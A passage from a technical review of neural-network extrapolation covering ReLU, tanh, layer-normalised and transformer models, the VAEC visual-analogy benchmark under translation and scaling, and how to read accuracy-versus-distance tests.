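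The theorem measures distance from the origin, not from the training data, which matters if the training region is far from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, observes that rotating the inputs about the origin leaves the kernel unchanged but translating them does not. Kim moves the training region infinitely far away and evaluates the network near the origin. The continuation there is quadratic, so its second derivative may be nonzero but its higher derivatives are zero. One interpretation is that the test point lies among the breakpoints clustered near the origin, where the slope can keep changing.

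Kim's result is compatible with Theorem 1, which applies only to points far from the origin. It gives no reason to expect the right quadratic, so it does not fix the failure on x². It also describes an extreme limit, in which the kernel is nearly the same for every pair of training points and Kim has to add a small regularising term to solve for the coefficients. The result is best read as a warning that ReLU networks extrapolate linearly only under a certain condition.

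### When a straight line is the right answer

If the target function is piecewise linear, continuing the last piece can be correct. Rocha and colleagues, whose main example is |x|, report that a ReLU network extrapolates with essentially zero error when its training interval includes the corner at zero and so covers both pieces. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also piecewise linear, but training data from three of the teeth contain no information about where the other corners are.

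Xu and colleagues had more mixed results with |x| and with sums such as |x₁| + |x₂|. Some of their networks continued these functions correctly, but others, trained with different settings, did not. A network may learn a different function even when it can represent the right one and its training data cover every linear piece of it.

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues gives a firmer guarantee for linear targets of the form g(x) = β·x. It applies when the training region contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a cube or sphere centred on the origin does. A two-layer ReLU network in the neural tangent kernel regime then converges to the target over the whole input space as the number of training examples grows.

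A companion result, Lemma 1, shows that with d inputs, 2d examples are enough if they are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. Each hidden unit is on for half of all directions, so apart from borderline cases, it is on for exactly one vector from each opposite pair. Every unit therefore gets d independent examples, as many as there are coefficients in β. Xu and colleagues checked this by computing the kernel solution for 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

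Moving the training region away from the origin breaks the condition. With one input there are two directions, left and right, and the interval [1, 2] covers only the right. The proof of Theorem 2 leaves out biases, so every unit has its breakpoint at zero and is on either for positive inputs or for negative ones. Examples of y = x from [1, 2] determine the slope for positive inputs. The units that are on for negative inputs output zero on all these examples, so the kernel solution gives them no weight, and the network returns 0 at x = −1 instead of −1.

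The loss of directions is greater with two inputs. The square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] meets every ray from the origin. Adding 3 to both coordinates gives [2, 4] × [2, 4], which meets only the rays between about 27 and 63 degrees, a tenth of the full circle. Doubling the moved square about the origin gives [4, 8] × [4, 8], which meets exactly the same rays, so enlarging the region this way adds no directions. Subtracting the centre of the square from every input before training would restore the missing directions.

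Ordinary linear regression would recover the target from the moved square without difficulty, because it cannot represent functions that bend elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear targets with 10,000 examples and 1, 2 or 32 inputs. The training inputs reached 5 or 10 from the origin and the test inputs up to 20 or 50. Networks trained on data from all directions extrapolated well under many settings. Errors became much larger when the researchers kept the same test data but restricted the training data, either by fixing the first input at 0.1 or by allowing only positive or only negative values for some or all of the inputs.

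Fixing an input is a harsh test. Even linear regression with an intercept would fail it, because the fixed input only adds a constant to the output. Restricting an input to one sign is more informative, because linear regression would pass that test. These experiments do not show that the condition is necessary. Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition, and some networks may succeed without meeting it.

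The theorem assumes infinite width and unlimited data, so it does not rule out the failures in the identity experiment in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, even though the training interval there covers both directions. A finite network can end training with a slightly wrong slope. The choice of error measure may also explain some of the contrast with the results of Xu and colleagues, who report percentage error. If a slope is off by 1 per cent, the absolute error grows from 0.05 at x = 5 to 0.2 at x = 20, but the percentage error is 1 per cent at both points.

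## Why other networks level off outside the training region

A ReLU network can follow a straight line indefinitely because a ReLU unit's output has no upper limit. The outputs of tanh units, sigmoid units and normalisation layers are bounded, so networks with these parts usually approach a constant far from their training data. This flattening, called saturation, prevents enormous outputs, but the constant is right only if the target levels off at the same value.

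### Tanh and sigmoid networks

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve like tanh, but its values lie between 0 and 1. Both flatten quickly. tanh(z) is 0.76 at z = 1, 0.995 at z = 3 and 0.9999 at z = 5. For large positive x, a unit a·tanh(wx + b) is therefore almost exactly a or −a, depending on the sign of w, and a sum of such units is almost exactly constant.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove this for tanh and sigmoid MLPs with any number of layers. For one input and one output, their result for large x is

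|f(x) − f₊| ≤ C·e^(−κ(x − r)),

where f₊ is the constant on the right, r is the right-hand edge of the training interval, and C and κ are positive numbers that depend on the network's parameters. A matching bound holds on the left.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The input to a first-layer unit grows in proportion to x, and tanh(z) differs from 1 or −1 by at most 2e^(−2|z|), so the first layer's outputs approach constants exponentially fast. The second layer therefore receives nearly constant inputs, and because neither tanh nor the sigmoid magnifies differences between inputs, its outputs also approach constants exponentially fast. The same reasoning applies to each later layer and to the final sum.

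Dakhmouche and Gorji say in their main text that this convergence happens as the input approaches the border of the training region, but in their appendix they prove only the weaker claim that it happens as x goes to infinity. The edge r is only a reference point, and any other point would work with a different C.

The weights determine how soon the output flattens. The single unit 100·tanh(x/100) differs from x by at most about 0.004 on [−5, 5]. It returns 14.9 at x = 15 and 76 at x = 100, and it flattens only when x is in the hundreds. A tanh network could therefore continue the identity function well past the training region, but training does not usually seem to produce such weights. In the identity experiment in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, sharply curved functions such as tanh did worst outside the training range.

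Dakhmouche and Gorji blame poor extrapolation on building blocks that are too alike, and they measure variety by the differential equations that the blocks satisfy. Their remedy is a weighted sum of sigmoid subnetworks with different numbers of layers. They compared it with a standard sigmoid network on four targets and report these mean squared errors outside the training region:

| Target | Standard network | Modified network |
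|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complicated periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 0.5 on a full period of the sine, so the modified network's improvement on that target is large. On the tanh target, the modified network's error is about four times the standard network's, because tanh levels off and a standard network's saturated output is therefore close to correct.

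The modified network is still a sum of sigmoid networks, so the same proposition applies and it must also level off. Any gain has to come from the stretch before that point. The results on electricity data fit this explanation. The modified network's error was 23 per cent lower on the shortest of four test windows, but only 1 per cent lower on the longest.

### One layer normalisation is enough to bound the output

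ReLU networks can also level off if they contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs for a single input from each output and divides the results by the outputs' standard deviation. Suppose a layer computes x + 1, 2x and 3x. At x = 10 these are 11, 20 and 30, which become −1.20, −0.04 and 1.25. At x = 1,000 they are 1,001, 2,000 and 3,000, which become −1.22, 0.00 and 1.22. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers even though the input is a hundred times larger.

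Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a general version for infinitely wide, fully connected networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. Averaged over random starting parameters, the trained network's output f(x) is again a sum of kernel values K(x, xᵢ) with coefficients cᵢ fixed by training, so it depends on x only through K. In a ReLU network without normalisation, K(x, xᵢ) grows without limit as x moves away in a direction at an acute angle to xᵢ. Ziomek and colleagues show that for some finite training sets these growing terms do not cancel, so f(x) is unbounded.

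With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, K(x, x) becomes a ratio of two quantities that grow at the same rate with the length of x. It therefore stays below some constant C. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|K(x, xᵢ)| ≤ √(K(x, x)·K(xᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ C,

and |f(x)| can never exceed C(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|), however far away x is. Ziomek and colleagues also print an explicit bound that grows with the square root of the largest training label. That cannot be right in general, because doubling every label doubles the average prediction. The conclusion that the output is bounded does not depend on that formula.

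The squares of n normalised outputs always add up to n, which limits how large a fixed network's output can be. But that limit depends on the weights after the normalisation, which may be huge. Ziomek and colleagues show that, among all parameter settings that minimise the training loss, a network with layer normalisation can still reach arbitrarily large outputs. Their bound therefore depends on how training chooses among those settings, which is why they need the kernel.

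Ziomek and colleagues tested the theory on networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on a sine, a line and a quadratic. Over five random starts, the networks without normalisation roughly continued the trend at the edge of the training region. The networks with normalisation soon levelled off, and it made little difference whether they normalised before the first hidden layer, the last or all of them. On the line, the networks without normalisation extrapolated better because the line doesn't level off. Ziomek and colleagues say that a stable extrapolation need not be correct.

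Bounded outputs helped in a test on proteins. Ziomek and colleagues used nine physical and chemical features to predict a measure of structural difference in a dataset of 45,730 examples. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested on larger ones.

| Model | R² on smaller proteins | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
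| ReLU network with layer normalisation | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because it is an ensemble of decision trees, but it did no better on larger proteins than the network without normalisation. Bounded predictions were therefore not enough for a good score, and the normalised networks must also have levelled off at more suitable values.

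In a second test, networks predicted a person's age from a photograph. The training images came from four ethnicity labels (White, Black, Asian and Indian), and the test images from a fifth, "Others". Normalisation before the first hidden layer gave an R² of 0.47 on the fifth group, and normalisation before every hidden layer gave 0.42, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both scored higher than the network without normalisation. This is useful evidence about a change of population, but little evidence about translation or scaling, because nobody knows how far the new faces lay from the training faces, or whether they lay outside the training region at all.

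### Limits on the output range

A network can also fail because the correct answer, rather than the input, lies outside the training range. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers between 500 and 1,500, with each digit as a separate symbol. They then tested it on pairs of numbers between 0 and 2,500, with at least one number outside the training range. It answered correctly only when the sum was between 1,000 and 3,000, the smallest and largest sums in training. The sum of 300 and 1,400 is within those limits, although 300 is smaller than any number in the training data, while the sum of 1,700 and 1,600 is outside them.

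The transformer failed on some sums even inside the band. It got 86 per cent of held-out sums from the training square right but only 13 per cent of the test sums. If the test pairs were evenly spread, about half had sums in the band, so it solved roughly a quarter of those. The region where it succeeded also changed with the random seed.

Fujisawa and Kanai suggest that this limit arises because answers outside the training range never helped reduce the loss. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Saturating units are not needed to explain the limit, since a model that writes its answers as digits can write 3,300 as easily as 2,300.

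Similar limits appear in transformers that learn functions in context. Such a model receives pairs (x₁, g(x₁)), (x₂, g(x₂)), … in its prompt, followed by a new x, and must predict g(x) without changing its parameters. An early paper, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), reported encouraging results for linear functions of 20 inputs, with errors on prompts unlike those in training growing gradually and staying close to those of least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions.

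Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained over 30 small transformers on functions ax + b. In one set of experiments, a, b and x all came from −5 to 5, so no training output could exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When the prompt contained examples of 9x, their largest model followed the function up to about 30 and then kept returning roughly 30. At x = 4, for example, it predicted about 30 instead of 36, even though 4 is within the training range for x. The model also levelled off at about −30, and its predictions became erratic for still larger values.

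Naim and colleagues call these limits boundary values and conjecture that the model memorises the extremes of its training outputs. The match with 30 supports this, but memorisation cannot fully explain the limits, because models trained on normally distributed values, which have no maximum, also levelled off, at about 13.7 with 12 layers and about 12 with 6 layers.

### Final normalisation and attention in transformers

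A follow-up paper, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025), gives an architectural reason for the limits. Many transformers normalise their internal values just before the step that turns them into a prediction. That step then receives a vector of limited length, so its output is bounded. A non-constant polynomial is unbounded over the real numbers, so no such model can match one everywhere.

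In transformers, unlike in the MLPs of Ziomek and colleagues, the position of the normalisation matters. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so large values can bypass the internal normalisation layers. Only the final normalisation limits the network's output.

To test how much of the failure this explains, Naim and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. They then widened the coefficient range to between −σ and σ and kept the input range the same. Least squares solves all these problems exactly. For linear functions, the transformer's mean squared error was 0.000009 at σ = 1, 0.04 at σ = 2, 4.29 at σ = 5 and 27.06 at σ = 10. Some of this increase is expected because larger coefficients produce larger answers. But the error also rose relative to the error from always answering zero, from almost nothing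 at σ = 1 to 65 per cent at σ = 10.

They also trained the same model without the final normalisation. It did very well at σ = 1 and its output had no fixed maximum, but its error at σ = 10 was 35.98, higher than with the normalisation. When they multiplied all the example outputs in a prompt by the same factor, the model's predictions grew by less than that factor, whereas least squares predictions grow by exactly that factor. The final normalisation therefore explains why the output is bounded, but the model still does not learn a correct rule without it.

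Their second suspected cause is attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its prompt. It gives each position a score z and a weight proportional to eᶻ. If one of 81 positions scores 5 above the next highest, it receives at least 65 per cent of the weight, and if it scores 10 above, it receives at least 99.6 per cent. An input far from the training region can widen the gap between scores, so that the prediction depends on very few examples.

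Naim and colleagues measured how concentrated attention is with the effective context size, 1/(a₁² + … + aₙ²), where the a's are the attention weights. It equals n if all weights are the same and 1 if one position has all the weight. In the first layer it fell to about 1.8 when new inputs came from the range −9 to 9. This shows that attention narrows as predictions get worse, but not that the narrowing causes the errors. Flattening the weights in a trained model did not help, and neither did training new models with flatter weights or with other kinds of attention.

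A wider training range helped but also had a drawback. Naim and colleagues varied the range of training inputs and coefficients, then tested on linear functions with inputs between −1 and 1. The next table gives the mean squared errors.

| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
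| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

Training on −5 to 5 moves the sharp rise in error outwards but raises the error at σ = 1 about a thousandfold. The last row shows a failure inside the training range, which Naim and colleagues attribute to the huge scale and variance of the training outputs rather than to extrapolation.

The problem also occurred with ten inputs, in an experiment whose prompts came from random ReLU networks. On the training range, the transformer's squared error was 23 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. This rose to 77 per cent when each input's range was three times as wide. As a single new input moved outwards, the predictions settled to constants. The targets were ReLU functions, which continue in straight lines, so a plain ReLU network's extrapolation would have been closer to the truth here.

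### Returning to the best constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed that as image and text inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions move towards the optimal constant solution. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. For squared error it is the mean label, and for an ordinary classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

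Their tests used image datasets such as CIFAR10, ImageNet, OfficeHome and UTKFace, as well as skin-lesion images and Amazon reviews. Some shifts were artificial, such as added noise, and others were natural, such as drawings in place of photographs. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the test set from the training set. Its average score is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when it separates them perfectly. Predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant on test sets with higher scores, across three loss functions and several architectures.

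This score measures how easily the data can be told apart, not how far they have moved. An interval translated just beyond its own width is already perfectly separable from the original, so moving it a hundred times farther would not raise the score. The results therefore show a trend as inputs become unfamiliar, but not what happens as they move farther away once they are perfectly separable.

In the proposed mechanism, training makes the weights of the later layers respond mainly to a few directions in the space of internal features. Features from unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which do not change with the input, and in the trained networks their contribution was close to the optimal constant. Kang and colleagues measured both the shrinkage and this closeness in networks for handwritten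 digits and CIFAR10. The outputs themselves need not shrink, since models that also predicted their own uncertainty gave larger uncertainty values on less familiar inputs.

The optimal constant depends on the loss, so the designer can choose which output a network falls back on. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. Networks that learned to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images got noisier, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

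Adversarial inputs, altered to fool the network, did not follow the pattern, and Kang and colleagues left open which other shifts would break it. In a later ten-input experiment by Naim and colleagues, which used a different task and architecture, the predictions approached different constants along different axes and in the positive and negative directions. If they had returned to one best constant, they would have approached the same value everywhere.

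### Which networks diverge and which level off

Many of the image networks in these tests used ReLU units, which seems to conflict with the straight lines of the previous section, but the kind of shift explains much of the difference. Noise and drawing styles change the pattern of an image but roughly preserve its length as a vector. The theory of Kang and colleagues assumes that every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, and a large scaling shift breaks that assumption. For a ReLU network without biases, f(kx) = k·f(x) for every positive k, so features that shrink because an input points in an unfamiliar direction grow again when the input is scaled up.

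A classifier's output can also level off because of its last step, usually a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In a two-class classifier, a score gap of 3 gives the leading class a probability of 0.95. If the input moves twice as far out and the gap doubles to 6, the probability rises to 0.998. The scores keep moving apart, while the probability levels off near 1 rather than near the class frequencies. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their data.

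| Network and task | Behaviour far from the training data |
|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU MLP, regression, no normalisation | Usually a sloping line |
| Tanh or sigmoid MLP, regression | A constant on each side |
| ReLU MLP with layer normalisation, regression | Bounded, and nearly flat in experiments |
| Transformer with final normalisation, in-context regression | Bounded, often flat and sometimes erratic |
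| Image or text classifier, noisy or restyled inputs | Often close to the class frequencies |
| ReLU classifier, greatly enlarged inputs | Often near-certain of one class |

The number of inputs may also affect how soon a ReLU network starts to diverge. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that with very many inputs, the kernel is almost constant until the input values become fairly large. If so, an image network's outputs could stay nearly constant over most of the unfamiliar images anyone tests and still grow without limit farther out.

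## Visual analogies tested at increasing distances

Researchers who generate their own images can control exactly how far the images move, a distance that Kang and colleagues' score does not measure. Webb and colleagues did this with the green squares described earlier, and their network lost most of its accuracy in the first step out of the training region.

### Squares with 42 levels

Each picture in the Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge (VAEC) benchmark shows one green square, described by four quantities: size, brightness, horizontal position and vertical position. Each quantity has 42 levels. According to the dataset's notes, *Visual Analogy Extrapolation Challenge (VAEC)* (Webb, 2020), a picture has 128 by 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The network therefore receives 49,152 numbers for each picture but needs only the four quantities they encode. If all 42 positions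 along each axis fit inside the picture, neighbouring positions are at most about three pixels apart.

In a problem of the form A:B::C:D, one quantity varies and the other three stay fixed. The network receives A, B and C and has to pick D from seven pictures, so random guessing succeeds 14.3 per cent of the time. The six wrong options include A, B and C.

Training uses Region 1, which covers levels 1 to 7 of all four quantities and allows 7⁴ = 2,401 different squares. Region 2 covers levels 8 to 14 of every quantity, and so on up to Region 6, which covers levels 36 to 42. The scaling tests multiply levels 1 to 7 by a factor from 1 to 6, so Scale 6 uses levels 6, 12, 18, ..., 42. Every region and every scale has 19,040 problems.

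Here is one size problem under both kinds of shift.

| | Training | Region 3 (add 14) | Scale 3 (multiply by 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of A, B and C | 1, 4, 3 | 15, 18, 17 | 3, 12, 9 |
| Sizes on offer | 1 to 7 | 15 to 21 | 3, 6, 9, … 21 |
| Correct size | 6 | 20 | 18 |
| Brightness | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Horizontal position | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Vertical position | 5 | 19 | 15 |

The correct option is the second largest square in all three versions, but translation and scaling are difficult in different ways. B is three levels larger than A in training and in Region 3, but nine levels larger at Scale 3. Translation therefore combines familiar differences with unfamiliar levels, while scaling usually makes both unfamiliar. In training, A and B differ by at most five levels, because all four pictures must be different and fit within seven levels, whereas at Scale 6 they can differ by 30.

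Region 3 and Scale 3 have the same highest level, 21, but the average level is 18 in Region 3 and 12 in Scale 3. The averages are 39 in Region 6 and 24 in Scale 6. A network could do better on Scale 6 than on Region 6 simply because the test squares are closer to the training squares.

The choice of origin matters here too. The data files number the levels from 0 to 41, so training levels 1 to 7 are stored as 0 to 6. Multiplying the stored numbers would not reproduce the scaling test.

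### How the network picks an answer

The network has two parts. A convolutional encoder, which slides small filters across a picture to detect local patterns, turns each picture into a list of numbers. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, then takes the lists for A, B, C and one of the options and gives that option a score. The network scores all seven options this way and chooses the one with the highest score.

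The correct answer here is always one of seven options, so this network never has to produce a value beyond its training outputs, as the addition transformer of Fujisawa and Kanai did. It can still run into saturation inside the LSTM. At each step t, a memory unit updates its memory c and its output h by

c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t and h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t).

The gates f, i and o come from sigmoid functions and g from a tanh, so none exceeds 1 in size. The memory starts at zero and can grow in size by at most 1 at each step, so after four pictures it is between −4 and 4, and h is between −1 and 1. A score computed as a weighted sum of these outputs is bounded however large the encoder's numbers become. If those numbers grow far beyond their training range, the gates approach their limits, and the seven options may get almost the same score.

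### Most of the loss comes at the first step

Without any normalisation, the network scored 94.8 per cent in Region 1, 23.9 per cent in Region 2 and 16.7 per cent in Region 6. Accuracy fell 71 percentage points between Regions 1 and 2, and only 7 more by Region 6. The later decline could only be small because accuracy in Region 2 was already little above chance.

The network's 16.7 per cent in Region 6 is above the 14.3 per cent expected from blind guessing, but this small advantage is not evidence that it was still solving analogies. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since it is only about a quarter of a point for one network's score on 19,040 problems. However, a solver that ignored the analogy, ruled out A, B and C, and guessed among the other four options would score 25 per cent. The network was already slightly below that in Region 2.

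Batch normalisation did even worse. For each unit, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed over a batch of examples. At test time it commonly uses averages saved from training instead, and with these the network's accuracy fell to 6.3 per cent in Region 6.

A simple case shows why saved statistics don't help. Suppose one of the encoder's outputs is the level itself. Over levels 1 to 7 its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so normalisation gives (level − 4)/2. The training values then run from −1.5 to 1.5, but the values in Region 6 run from 16 to 19. Normalisation changes only the units, so Region 6 is still far outside the training range. A tanh unit with weight 1 gives clearly different outputs at −1.5 and 1.5, but its outputs at 16 and 19 differ by less than one part in a trillion.

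Saturation alone would push accuracy towards chance, so a score below half of chance suggests a systematic preference for wrong answers. A network could easily have such a preference because the options include A, B and C. If it picked one of these three pictures three times in four, and otherwise guessed among the rest, it would score 6.25 per cent. It is unknown whether the batch-normalised network did this.

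Webb and colleagues also tried layer normalisation inside the LSTM. Layer normalisation does not depend on saved training values, but it can erase the differences that an analogy requires. In the earlier example of a layer that computes x + 1, 2x and 3x, the first normalised value changes from −0.71 to −1.07 as x goes from 1 to 2, but none of the three values changes by as much as 0.001 as x goes from 36 to 37. Temporal context normalisation, which computes its statistics over the pictures of one problem, considerably outperformed the competing methods.

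Accuracy was much lower outside the training region and tended to fall further with distance. Webb and colleagues describe this fall as monotonic, meaning that accuracy never rises from one step to the next, but in their results it does rise for some methods.

### The scaling results

Wu and colleagues, in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, reran Webb and colleagues' best model on the scaling tests and compared it with a version that contains Hadamard products, which multiply the outputs of two layers unit by unit. Multiplication lets a network continue along a curve. For instance, ReLU(x)·ReLU(x) is x² for positive x. The table gives both models' mean accuracies over eight runs and the levels that each test shares with the training data.

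| Scale | Highest level | Training levels reused | Rerun of the best model | With Hadamard products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | all | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 14 | 2, 4, 6 | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 21 | 3, 6 | 55.5% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 35 | 5 | 42.6% | 45.3% |
| 6 | 42 | 6 | 40.4% | 42.9% |

The products raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points from Scale 3 onwards and lowered it by 2.5 points at Scale 2. Wu and colleagues do not report the spread across the eight runs for this test, so differences of this size may be partly chance. There is also no strong reason to expect a large gain, because a product helps a network follow a target that keeps getting steeper, whereas an analogy requires the network to compare two differences.

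The decline is more gradual here than in the translation results. The rerun model lost 23 points at the first step, 21 at the second and 15 over the last three. This does not show that scaling is easier than translation, because the rerun model used temporal context normalisation and the network that fell to 23.9 per cent in Region 2 did not. The scaled squares are also closer to the training data on average, and some of their levels are not new.

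Reused levels matter less for complete squares than for single quantities, because only 3⁴ = 81 of the 2,401 squares at Scale 2, or 3.4 per cent, have all four quantities at reused levels. Every problem at Scale 2 lies at least partly outside the training region, because its options always extend to level 14. However, the brightness and position in a size problem may have appeared in training, which never happens in Regions 2 to 6.

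A solver could reach the final accuracies of about 40 per cent (chance is 14.3 per cent) by detecting only whether the quantity increases or decreases from A to B, and not by how much. It would rule out A, B and C, keep the options on the correct side of C, and guess among them. There are 52 ways to choose four different levels out of seven so that D is as far above C as B is above A, and another 52 for decreases. If all of these are equally common, this strategy scores about 43 per cent. The rerun model scored 46.3, 42.6 and 40.4 per cent at the last three scales. These scores do not show that it used this strategy, but they are no evidence that it measured the size of the change at those distances.

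### Four shifts at once

In Region 2, the square in a size problem has a new size, brightness and position, so the benchmark cannot show which change caused a wrong answer. For example, the encoder may have failed to locate the square even though the LSTM could have compared its sizes correctly.

Dividing each quantity's 42 levels into six groups of seven gives 6⁴ = 1,296 blocks of squares. VAEC's translation test uses only the six along the diagonal from low levels of all four quantities to high levels of all four. It therefore never tests a network on, say, new brightness levels combined with familiar levels of the other three quantities. It also always trains networks on low levels and tests them on higher ones, so it doesn't show whether a network trained on Region 6 would fail in the same way on Region 1.

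In a supplement, Webb and colleagues analyse their results by the quantity that varies in each problem, which the dataset records. This analysis can show, for instance, that brightness analogies are harder than size analogies in a given region, but it cannot separate the effect of new brightness levels from that of new positions, because both kinds of problem have new levels of all four quantities.

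The steps are also too coarse to show where the failure begins. Region 2 runs from level 8, the first level past the training region, to level 14. Its average of 23.9 per cent could come from a network that fails from level 8 onward, or from one that succeeds at levels 8 and 9 and fails at every level beyond. Results for each level would distinguish the two, at least along the diagonal.

The starting figure of 94.8 per cent may come from problems that the network trained on, since Webb lists only a training file for Region 1 and five test files for the other regions. If so, part of the first drop may reflect memorisation rather than the shift. Memorisation seems unlikely to explain most of a 71-point drop, but testing the network on held-out problems from Region 1 would show how much it contributed.

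### Plain squares and ordinary images

Webb and colleagues wanted a test that let them plot accuracy against distance from the convex hull of the training data. A plain square suits this because four numbers describe it completely. A photograph of a street has no such short description, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether one street scene is twice as far from the training data as another.

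*A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) compares VAEC with an earlier set of visual analogies by Hill and colleagues and notes that only VAEC focuses explicitly on extrapolation. The earlier set has richer rules that carry over between shapes and lines, but only one of its five test conditions uses attribute values beyond the training range. VAEC has one simple rule and five distances for each kind of shift.

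Results on green squares may not carry over to real images. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, make a similar complaint about visual reasoning research in general, which they think has relied too much on simple shapes without asking whether its methods apply to real-world data. They used temporal context normalisation in their own model, but tested it on other puzzles, including analogies between photographs. Those tests cover a wider range of images but do not measure distance from the training region in known steps.

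*KiVA* (2025) used 4,300 changes to everyday objects to compare large multimodal models, which accept images and text, with adults and children aged three to five. The models, which are now old, included GPT-4V and o1. They could often identify what had changed but had trouble quantifying the change and applying it to a new object. Children and adults did much better. *KiVA* also calls applying a change to a new object "extrapolation", but that object may have been common in a model's training data. The results therefore show how well models apply a rule to another object, not how well they perform far from their training region.

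Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, dispute the premise of the benchmark, stated by Webb and colleagues, that current networks are largely limited to interpolating between their training examples. In standard image collections such as CIFAR-10, the test images all lie outside the convex hull of the training images, yet networks classify most of them correctly. The test images lie outside the hull both in raw pixels and in the 64 features of a trained network's last hidden layer. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point of the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent.

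They are right that a network does not necessarily fail on inputs outside the hull of its training data. Their further claim that CIFAR-10 requires extrapolation similar to VAEC is less convincing. The CIFAR-10 test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so they lie within the support of that distribution, even though they fall outside the hull of the finite training sample. Region 2 in VAEC lies outside both the support and the hull of its training data.

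The CIFAR-10 and VAEC tests also seem to involve very different amounts of extrapolation, although distances in pixels and in levels are not directly comparable. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull by 1 to 27 per cent of its diameter. In VAEC, where one level is one unit of distance, the hull of Region 1 has a diameter of 12, the distance between a square with every quantity at level 1 and one with every quantity at level 7. The nearest square in Region 2 is 2 units outside the hull, or 17 per cent of the diameter, but only 11 of that region's 2,401 squares are within 27 per cent. The farthest square in Region 6 is 70 units away, almost six diameters.

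Later researchers have also reused the layout without the pictures. *Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Cell Code Supports Out of Distribution* (2023) replaced the squares with pairs of integers and tested nine regions. A solver given the integers directly does not have to extract them from pixels, so its mistakes cannot come from errors in processing the image.

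## How to design and read a distance test

A distance curve plots a network's accuracy or error against how far the test region lies from the training region. The curve may be a cliff, as in the visual analogy tests, where most of the accuracy disappeared at the first step. It may also be a slope, with some loss at every step, or a plateau, with no further change beyond a certain distance. A single test set outside the training region gives only one point on the curve, which is not enough to tell these shapes apart.

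### Averages over a test region

Suppose an idealised ReLU network computes x² exactly on its training region, [−3, 3], and continues in a straight line on each side, as 5|x| − 6. Both formulas give 9 at the edges. Beyond them the error is x² − 5|x| + 6, which reaches 12 at x = 6 and 42 at x = 9.

| Test region | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| [−6, 6], the training region enlarged by two | 2.25 |
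| The new part of [−6, 6] alone | 4.5 |
| [3, 9], the training region translated by 6 | 15 |

The first score is half the second because half of [−6, 6] is training region, where the error is zero. The third is the largest because points in the translated window lie 3 beyond the edge of the training region on average, compared with 1.5 for the new part of the enlarged region. The scores describe one network with the same error at each x, but someone who saw 2.25 and 15 in separate papers might wrongly conclude that translation is much harder than scaling.

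Splitting the translated window into narrow bands shows what the average of 15 leaves out.

| Band | Mean absolute error | Mean true value | Error as a share of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 7% |
| 4 to 5 | 3.8 | 20.3 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 8.8 | 30.3 | 29% |
| 6 to 7 | 15.8 | 42.3 | 37% |
| 7 to 8 | 24.8 | 56.3 | 44% |
| 8 to 9 | 35.8 | 72.3 | 50% |

The network's error is small in the first of the six bands and very large in the last, and the average error is close to the error in only one band.

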